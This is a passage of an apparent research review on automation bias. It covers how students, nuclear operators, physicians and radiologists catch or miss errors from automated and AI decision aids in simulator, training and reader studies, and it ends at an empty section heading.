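Working with licensed crews is expensive, so the NRC has asked how far novices can stand in for them. Its Human Performance Test Facility has simulators at the agency's headquarters in Maryland and at the University of Central Florida. Researchers cut the number of controls on the panels by 43% to make the work about as complex for a novice as work on the full panels is for an operator. They took three kinds of task from emergency procedures. Checking means finding a valve or gauge and confirming its state once, detection means watching a gauge for several minutes until it crosses a limit, and response implementation means finding a control and opening or shutting it.

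The first three experiments used novices. In the fourth, formerly licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator, and a former operator from the research team played the supervisor. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that workload was broadly similar in the two groups, with some differences in detail. The volume also describes Experiments 6 and 7, which added automation. All the participants were students, and each worked with two researchers who played the rest of the crew from a script.

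In experiment 6, a computer evaluated each step as 45 students went twice through 25 steps of a procedure for a total loss of alternating current. In one run they had to approve or overrule each evaluation, and in the other the computer went ahead unless they stopped it within a set time. They responded faster when the computer went ahead by default (7.3 seconds on average, against 8.8) but rated time pressure higher (28 out of 100, against 19). Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time limit was demanding. Two of the 25 evaluations were wrong, but the researchers measured performance only by speed, so the experiment cannot show how many students caught the errors.

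Experiment 7 did record accuracy. Its 31 students worked through 45 steps. In 20 of them, which formed a new task, the computer proposed a rate for changing the plant's power, and the student had to reject any rate above 50 megawatts a minute. The computer was wrong on six of the 45 steps, and the students knew it would sometimes err. They got 97% of the power steps right, 94% of the checking steps, 92% of the response steps and 83% of the detection steps. They also monitored a separate group of gauges without the computer's help and caught only 58% of the low readings.

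The students missed four in ten low readings even though they were not overloaded, rating their workload at about 17 out of 100. Watkins and colleagues think underload may be the greater danger, because brain measurements pointed to low alertness. This matters for designs in which one operator supervises several reactors on the assumption that automation frees up attention, because spare attention did not keep these students from missing readings.

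Watkins and colleagues also report how much the students depended on the automation. For checking and power steps, though, their formula counts rejecting a wrong evaluation as dependence, so the figure is the same as the accuracy. The accuracy still gives a minimum for the share of the computer's errors that students caught. The computer was right on 15 of the 17 checking steps, so a student who accepted every evaluation would have got 15 right. The average was 16.05, so students must have rejected an average of at least 1.05 of the two wrong evaluations, or about 53%. The true figure is higher if they also rejected some correct ones. The same calculation for the power steps gives at least 1.47 out of two, or 73%.

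These are minimum values for h0, the accuracy of a person whose aid is wrong. The minimums may differ because one error was easier to see than the other. A proposed rate of 60 megawatts a minute visibly breaks the rule, while a wrong report about a valve is discovered only if someone finds the valve and looks at it. An AI diagnosis would usually be harder to check than either.

In the easier version of the experiment, students who expected automation to be nearly perfect rejected fewer of the wrong power rates (a correlation of −0.47). In the harder version, the correlation was only −0.22 and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers tested many correlations on a small group, so the result is worth studying further but is not yet a reason to screen operators by their attitudes.

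Other nuclear experiments that Watkins and colleagues review had similarly mixed results. Jou and colleagues found in 2009 that automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not during alarm resets. In a 2021 experiment by Qing and colleagues, more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper procedures but also reduced situation awareness. Measured awareness improved, however, in the Halden procedure experiment. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how researchers measure awareness, so it makes sense to test each aid on the work it will support.

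### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin tested a control-room AI aid in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). The 92 participants who ran the plant were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. Each had an hour of training and an hour of scenarios.

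The researchers compared three kinds of guidance across four groups. The first group had paper procedures and an unranked alarm list, and the second had the same procedures with the alarms ranked by importance. The third group read the procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that suggested actions. All participants faced three scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the first, a pressure controller on a methanol tank failed, and participants could take over its job by operating a valve by hand. In the second, the valve itself failed, and they had to diagnose the fault and switch to a backup. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for cooling water both failed, so they had to monitor the reactor temperature and call a supervisor.

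Participants without ranked alarms took longer to respond, opened more screens than they needed and sometimes tried the wrong procedure first. Several participants did not notice the AI support's suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, while others turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to follow the procedure in full.

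Participants had trouble when they tried to follow both the procedure and the AI's suggestions. The suggestions largely repeated the procedure in another form, but some participants thought the two conflicted and then stopped using the AI. Nuclear crews must follow written procedures, so a crew with an AI aid would have two sets of guidance and would need to know in advance which takes precedence. The habit of turning to the AI when time is short is also worrying, because people are then least able to check it.

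In the last scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it exclusively. With so many alarms active, they felt compelled to deal with the others too. Operators may similarly resist an aid that tells them what to ignore, which could protect them when the aid is wrong but slow them down when it is right.

Amazu and colleagues present these as lessons from watching the sessions and leave the statistical comparison of the groups to other work. The observations show how people may misuse or abandon an aid, but not how often licensed operators would do so.

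### From simulators to licensed crews with AI

None of these experiments gave licensed operators advice from an AI aid that was sometimes wrong. The Halden test at the plant simulator used a faulty aid, but it was a conventional procedure system. The NRC tested faulty automation with students, and most participants in the Torino and Dublin experiment were also students. Any estimate of how often a licensed crew would catch an AI aid's errors is therefore an extrapolation.

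The small number of crews limits what even good results can show. If all eight crews in a test catch the wrong advice, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 30 crews and no misses, the upper limit is about 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 independent trials without a miss. Running many trials with the same crew helps less than these figures suggest, because a crew that has caught one error will be looking for the next.

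Operators in a simulator also expect trouble, because they know that the researchers have planned something and usually that it will happen within the hour. In experiment 7, the students met six wrong outputs in a single scenario. An operator using the aid imagined earlier, which errs once in 500 uses, would take about 15 years to meet that many at 200 uses a year. Error-catching rates from a simulator are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how alert people will be on an ordinary night shift. Watkins and colleagues add that a single session shows only how trust begins, and that over-trust may grow as operators get used to a system.

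Older automation is an imperfect stand-in for AI in simulator studies. A computerised procedure compares one reading with one limit, so an operator can check it against one gauge. A language model that attributes a falling water level to a faulty controller has combined many readings with general knowledge, so an operator may have to repeat much of the diagnosis to find a mistake. The plant crew that checked every tick had a short, definite action to perform each time. The meaning of "check everything" is much less clear for a paragraph of advice, and a plant would have to define it before training operators to do it.

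Students are a reasonable substitute for operators in some studies. The NRC's comparison of students with former operators supports using students to study workload in simple steps that follow a rule. It doesn't support using them to study trust in automation, which the researchers have not compared between the two groups, or diagnosis, where an operator's knowledge of the plant is the main defence against a plausible error. Watkins and colleagues defend using novices on the grounds that the first operators of a new reactor design will also lack experience. Those operators will be new to the design, but they will have had far more training than an hour or two with a simulator.

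Better studies are hard to run because access to simulators and operators is limited. Plants use their own simulators heavily for training, on average about 2,000 hours a year in a 1992 survey that Hall and colleagues cite, and engineers cannot easily reconfigure them to test new equipment. Research simulators are flexible but few, and qualified operators are hard to find. Idaho National Laboratory built its own simulator, starting in 2010, to address some of these problems. Its 15 touchscreen panels can reproduce the control room of almost any American plant, and plants supply operators for the tests because the laboratory works on upgrades they want. Operators could try an AI aid there before it is installed in their plant.

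A single laboratory is unlikely to test 300 crews, but plants already train their crews regularly in simulators, and the NRC has a database for recording how crews perform in that training. If fifty plants each gave six crews one piece of wrong advice during ordinary training and recorded what happened, they would have 300 trials in one training cycle.

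## Experiments on training people not to over-rely on an aid

Giving a crew wrong advice in a simulator shows how many errors the crew catches, and may also teach it to catch more. Researchers have tried three ways of preparing people for an aid that makes mistakes. They have warned people about the mistakes, let them encounter some during practice, and given them a general course on AI. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a later experiment, however, only one person in twenty followed a wrong diagnosis after encountering an earlier one during practice, compared with one in five among people who had only heard a warning. A plant would want that improvement even though some people still followed the wrong diagnosis.

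### Telling people that the aid errs

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, worked mainly on aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment they ran with Mark Burdick of NASA. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on the flight instruments.

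Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues published experiments in 2000 that tested remedies for automation bias. Two people monitoring together were as likely as one person to miss events that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In a separate experiment, making people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

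The result for pairs supports the earlier warning about relying on two checkers who read the same screen. The accountability result is harder to apply because licensed operators already answer for their decisions, so a plant may gain little from adding more accountability. Adding it could even increase over-reliance if managers asked crews to explain why they departed from the aid's advice but never why they agreed with it.

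Trainers can also warn people about an aid by giving them its error rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for underwater mines with an automatic recognition system, and researchers told some of them how often it gave false alarms. The informed participants trusted the system more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine whether the system gave few false alarms or many, while the uninformed participants' readiness changed with the false alarm rate. Knowing the error rate may therefore make people's judgement more consistent, but they can't use it to identify which outputs are wrong.

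### Letting people meet the errors

The best evidence on practice with errors comes from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which used a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and proposes what to do. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. They must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work. Because every reading needs a click, the researchers know which readings each person opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis.

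Manzey, Bahner and Hüper published the first of these experiments in 2006 and 2008. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they did not look at the instruments any more often when the aid raised no alarm, which suggested that they had learned to doubt its diagnoses but still relied on its alarms.

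Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training reduces over-reliance on it. They warned all 23 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others. The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid failed to report the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

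When the aid first failed to report a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. The students with experience also opened more readings in the quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14. By the second unreported fault, the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%, presumably because the other students had learned from the first.

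At the end, 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal numbers from both groups, so practice with missing alarms had not helped here. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. They also see one advantage in this narrow learning, because people who distrust only the part that failed can keep using the parts that work.

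In a later experiment by other researchers, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. A week later, they took a test in which the aid failed in both ways. People who had trained with missed faults relied very heavily on the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults. Any difference in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

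Two laboratories have found that the benefit of training depends on the kind of failure. A control-room aid might filter alarms, diagnose faults and suggest procedures, and a crew that has practised only with wrong diagnoses may still fail to notice a missing alarm. Language models complicate this further because all their answers appear in the same window and in the same style of prose. These experiments cannot show whether a user who catches an invented procedure number also becomes more careful about a wrong diagnosis.

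### How much one error teaches

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the largest Berlin experiment, which tested how one failure of the aid affects a person's response to the next. The researchers divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. The students had spent about four hours learning to find faults without the aid and had passed a test. According to an earlier report, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), they were all told that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every group a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones. The table gives the number of students who followed this later wrong diagnosis.

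| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed its wrong advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference is 16 percentage points, but with so few errors a rough 95% interval runs from about 3 to 29 points. The numbers are also too small to show whether the effect of the earlier failure had begun to fade after 20 correct diagnoses.

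The students' behaviour before the final failure supports the result. In the two groups that worked longest, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0%. The more careful students did not take significantly longer to reach a decision. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed at the higher level throughout. This is close to what a plant would want from training, since operators would come to accept the aid again and still check it.

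These students got clear feedback on their mistakes. If they accepted a wrong diagnosis and sent the wrong repair order, the alarm stayed red, so they discovered the mistake within minutes. In the experiment on missing alarms, the researchers made students write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute practice unit how they had done. Errors may teach much less without such feedback. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians trusted an AI's classifications and did not use the contradictory evidence they had to override them. In the second experiment, the treatment did not work at all, and the physicians did not realise it.

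An instructor who inserts a wrong diagnosis into an exercise therefore has to tell the crew afterwards that it was wrong and show them which reading contradicted it. Otherwise, a crew that accepted the diagnosis may leave the simulator thinking the aid was right again.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

A person can check all the necessary information and still miss an aid's error. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace.

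The researchers designed the experiment with 88 students to find out why. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling their readings.

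This suggests that a rule to check everything may not be enough. An operator could open the right display, glance at the containment pressure, circle the step and still not register that the pressure is rising, and the log would show the check as completed. Instructors could ask operators to say what value they expect before looking at a gauge and then read the actual value aloud, much as peer checkers already confirm the expected response before an action. It is conjecture that this would prevent the problem, but a simulator study could test it cheaply.

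The Berlin experiments tested engineering students with a few hours of practice on a simplified system, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which normally develop over months or years had to appear within hours. Licensed operators know their plant far better and might catch more errors without special training, which would leave less room for improvement. They might also have used the aid for years, which could make it easier to dismiss one bad experience in a simulator.

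### General courses on AI

Hospitals and universities are more likely to offer a course on AI than to offer practice with a particular aid's failures. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran two randomised trials with Pakistani physicians who had taken such courses. Both trials used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded.

The first trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place between December 2024 and May 2025. Its registration, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specified at least ten hours of training in using a large language model, writing prompts and evaluating the answers. Sixty physicians then had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, using conventional resources either alone or with the model. Expert graders scored their reasoning,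 including the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

The 58 physicians who finished scored 71.4% per case with the model and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Time per case was about the same. The university, LUMS, has since announced that the trial appeared in *Nature Health*, and gives the same scores, rounded.

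The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who had access to it. The physicians therefore missed some of its good advice, whether because they did not ask for it, asked badly or rejected it. A course that only taught them to be suspicious could have made them miss more of it.

All the Lahore physicians had taken the course, so the trial measured how much the model helped trained physicians and could not isolate the effect of the training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant gain when 50 American physicians got access to a language model. Training may not explain why the gain was large in Lahore, because the two trials also differed in their physicians and the conditions in which they practise.

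### What the trial with deliberate errors measured

The second Lahore trial bears more directly on over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, conducted between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Half of them could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The MedPath registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

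In the preprint, physicians who received unaltered advice had an average reasoning score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice contained errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

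These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the flawed cases, because half the cases in the flawed set had good advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, and those cases were as hard as the rest, the physicians must have got about 62% of them right. In the earlier notation, the person's accuracy is then about 0.91 when the aid is right (h1) and about 0.62 when it is wrong (h0).

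The trial had no group without the model, so h, the accuracy of unaided physicians on the same cases, is unknown. This matters for the claim that the errors caused automation bias, because a physician who ignored wrong advice completely would still do worse than a colleague with correct advice. Part of the 14 points is therefore the loss of good advice, and only the rest is harm from following bad advice. The first trial cannot be used to estimate h, because it had different physicians and reported a composite score instead of the share of correct first diagnoses.

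The physicians' scores fell by 14 points despite their 20-hour course, so the course did not make them immune to wrong advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show how much the course helped, if at all. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the course halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it had no effect.

A trial with four groups could distinguish these possibilities. Trained and untrained physicians would each receive either correct or flawed advice, and the effect of training would be the difference between the points each lost when the advice was flawed. With 22 physicians in each group and scores as variable as those in Lahore, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 points, small enough to detect a course that reduced a 28-point loss to 14 but not one that reduced it by only 5. A fifth group working without the model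 would show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The choice of GPT-4o matters less in this trial than in the first, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer errors of its own, but users might have more reason to trust it, and the remaining errors could be harder to recognise. A later Lahore trial used a newer model and tested a prompt on the display, instead of training, as a remedy.

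Medical students showed a similar pattern. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved. This study also had no control group without the lecture. The researchers suggest adding case practice and a debriefing by teachers, which would make the course more like the Berlin method.

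General courses may still be worth giving, because they can teach people to use a model well and probably make later practice easier to understand. But there is no comparable evidence that a course alone helps people catch more of an aid's errors. The Berlin students who had only heard a warning did much worse than those who had experienced the same kind of failure.

### Seeded errors during real work

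Training fades, so some industries test vigilance on the job. In airport X-ray screening, software projects a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real bag. The screener responds as usual, and the computer then reveals that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise never see one. The projected images provide practice and a record of how many each screener finds.

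Projected threats work because they are nearly harmless. The computer adds an artificial gun to the image, so missing it does not let a real weapon through, and the computer corrects the false impression within moments. Projected threats also test the screener's own search, not the ability to reject wrong advice. Someone who searches well may still be misled by a faulty aid. In one screening experiment, people missed more knives when an explosives detector marked the wrong place on the image.

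The closest proposal for a control room is Bye's tentative idea of mixing good and bad advice at random, which would use a language model's tendency to invent things to keep operators alert. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* raises a related possibility for future research, that deliberate automation failures might increase a person's ability.

The safety objection is serious. In the earlier example, an aid that was right 94% of the time and an operator who caught half its errors were together right in 94.2% of cases. Suppose the plant secretly replaced one piece of good advice in twenty with bad advice. If operators behaved as before, accuracy would fall to 92.0%. To get back to 94.2%, they would have to catch about 71% of all bad advice instead of 50%.

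If the software revealed each seeded error before anyone acted on it, that drawback would disappear, and any improvement in catching real errors would be a gain. This is hard to guarantee in a control room. A real fault could begin while a false diagnosis was still on the screen, and the crew would start with a wrong idea of the plant's condition. Hiding a true alarm would be worse than adding a false one. Operators who know the plant seeds errors might also mistake a strange but genuine output for another test.

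Offline work is a better place to start. An engineer who uses a language model to sort reports of past events has time to think, and the software could reveal a planted mistake before the finished work went to anyone else. Someone would still have to make sure that no planted mistake remained in the records.

The second objection, from Bainbridge, is that deliberate errors damage trust. In the Berlin experiment they did so temporarily, but the students kept checking carefully after their trust had partly recovered. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) found a similar temporary fall in trust when drivers of highly automated cars experienced malfunctions or had to take over. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limitations prevented the fall. Instructors could likewise tell trainees that some of the aid's outputs in an exercise will be wrong, but the exercise would then be a poorer measure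 of everyday vigilance.

Simulator training poses no danger to the plant and still provides far more practice than ordinary work. The operator in the earlier example meets a real error about once in two and a half years. Two seeded errors in each year's simulator training would provide five times as many, and an instructor would be there to explain them. How long the effect would last is uncertain, because even the experiment with 45 participants tested them after only a week. A plant could find out by inserting an unannounced error at the start of each training period, before any refresher, and comparing how many crews catch it from one year to the next.

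## Radiologists reading with AI findings and AI-drafted reports

Most participants in the training experiments were students, whereas radiology researchers have tested practising specialists, some with more than a decade of experience, on the kind of image they read at work.

### How a reader study works

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, usually with and without an aid, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery. Each read every scan twice, once with marks from a commercial AI program and once without.

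The researchers split the scans into two sets. One set had AI marks in the first session and the other had them in the second. This crossover design compares each reader's results with and without the aid, so a reader's skill cannot be mistaken for a benefit of the aid, and practice affects both conditions about equally. A washout period of at least four weeks between sessions gave readers time to forget the scans.

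Researchers also enrich the case mix by including far more disease than a clinic would see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a Swedish screening trial in which ordinary reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a test set with 40 cancers would need about 8,000 ordinary mammograms. Enrichment makes the experiment practical, but it also changes the task. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out that people miss more disease as it gets rarer (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Readers who keep finding cancers in a test may therefore search harder than they would in routine practice.

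Some studies have a weaker design. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 112 breast examinations without AI and again four weeks later with it. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents identified 72.0% without AI and 82.3% with it. But the unaided reading always came first, the residents could see their earlier answers, and nobody read the images a second time without AI, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

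### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal image to a probable cancer and guides the patient's follow-up care. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

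When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The radiologists never read without the supposed AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the experiment measured h1 and h0 but not h, the accuracy of an unaided reader. If every group would have scored 75% without the aid, the aid would have to be right about 92% of the time to help the inexperienced radiologists and about 80% of the time to help the very experienced ones.

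These results do not give an error rate for a clinic, because the aid was wrong in 30% of the main set, far too often for a product. If it had been wrong in 3% of cases and the very experienced radiologists had responded to its advice the same way, they would have rated about 81% of all mammograms correctly, compared with 71% in the experiment.

They might not have behaved the same way, though. Frequent errors could have made them suspicious, in which case they would catch fewer errors from a better aid. But the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust, and no patient depended on the answers. The score also measures correct ratings rather than cancers found, and some wrong ratings would not change a patient's treatment. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses. This one is strong evidence that specialists can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably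 show how often they do.

### Does experience protect people?

Three newer studies also compared people with different amounts of experience. Kim and colleagues chose ten scans in which the AI program had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. These were real mistakes by software already in use, unlike the errors in the 2023 experiment. They compared how each radiologist rated the same vessel with and without the false mark.

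Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-ray images. Each participant judged three examinations of an arm or hand, first without AI, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence. Students said the diagnosis changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

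Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 residents on 15 invented breast cases. The residents read a description of the findings and the AI's estimate of the cancer risk, but saw no images. Each case had one version with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

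The table shows how the least and most experienced people in each study performed. The first number in each pair is for correct advice or no advice, and the second is for wrong advice.

| Study | What the numbers measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct breast rating, with correct and wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Normal vessel rated certainly normal, without AI and with a false mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
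| Rainey and colleagues | Correct diagnosis, before and after wrong advice | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct plan for the patient, with correct and wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

Experienced people's performance dropped less in every study, but the sizes of the drops are not comparable. In the first and last rows of the table, as in the Lahore trial with deliberate errors, part of the drop comes from losing good advice. The groups are also small. Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists at each experience level, and the difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers could be due to chance.

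Residents near the end of their training lost about one point in the last study, while very experienced radiologists lost 37 in the first. The likely reason for this odd difference is the form of the evidence. The residents read invented cases that described the findings in words, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who knew what the findings meant could see the contradiction on the page. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the evidence before weighing it. All the advanced residents had also completed a period of work in breast radiology, so the study is as much evidence for the value of relevant practice as for the value of years of service.

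Inexperienced readers also gained the most from AI. In the aneurysm study, they found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. Their false alarms also seemed to increase. The share of patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, but the change was not statistically significant. A hospital that kept AI from its junior staff to protect them from false marks would also miss the extra aneurysms AI helps them find.

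The AI's errors were not concentrated on the examinations that the radiographers found hardest. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Before seeing its advice, participants were correct 62% of the time on the examinations it got wrong and 49% of the time on those it got right. This is one reason even a poor aid could raise overall accuracy from 52% to 61%. The result is a favourable example of independent judgement, but accuracy without AI was close to chance, and 40 of the 94 participants took the test on a phone.

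Even radiologists with the experience and skill to reject an AI finding can feel pressure to act on it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there. Another reader said that referring doctors become uneasy about such marks, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing.

### When the aid misses something

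Radiologists can examine a false mark, but nothing on the screen draws their attention to a cancer the AI missed. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. The researchers had selected the scans for true and false marks, so they could not test whether that confidence was safe.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested for automation bias in ten readers from the British breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers first worked alone and six weeks later used a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On these cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught)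 fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the tool.

False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the aneurysm study. On the 14 normal cases where the tool marked something, readers correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with AI. A possible reason is that a low suspicion score can reassure a reader even when the software should not have marked anything. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman for more tests, but only two did after the tool gave its marks scores of 35% and 10%.

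Both changes could also mean that readers had become less willing to recall anyone. The unaided session always came first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the second session. Still, a 32-point fall would be large for a change of habit over six weeks.

Eye-tracking data partly explain the lost detections. Readers fixated on the cancers the tool had missed 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. Together, these differences amount to roughly a tenth less time spent looking, which seems too little to explain a loss of almost half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer but did not recognise it or did not act on it, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

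Better-directed attention can also help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which readers detected breast cancer better with AI and paid more attention to suspicious areas. Readers who concentrate on the marked areas will benefit when the marks are in the right places, but may neglect the rest of the image when the marks are wrong.

An AI aid can still be beneficial overall even if readers catch fewer of the cancers it misses. Suppose a tool misses one cancer in ten and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those. Overall sensitivity falls by about 3.2 points, so the tool breaks even if it raises sensitivity on the other cancers by about 3.6 points. The Swedish screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it.

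There is also evidence that readers do not always defer to AI. *Women's Imaging Insider*, a newsletter from AuntMinnieEurope, mentions a Milan study in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that opinion came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Readers who see many false alarms have good reason to overrule them, but that habit may not help them find a cancer the AI has missed.

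Reading time is hard to interpret without accuracy data. In the aneurysm study, AI cut the average time from 179 to 136 seconds, and readers at every level of experience were faster. In the British study, reading took a median of 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, but sometimes a tool shows no marks because it has missed a cancer.

### How checking a draft differs from reading an image

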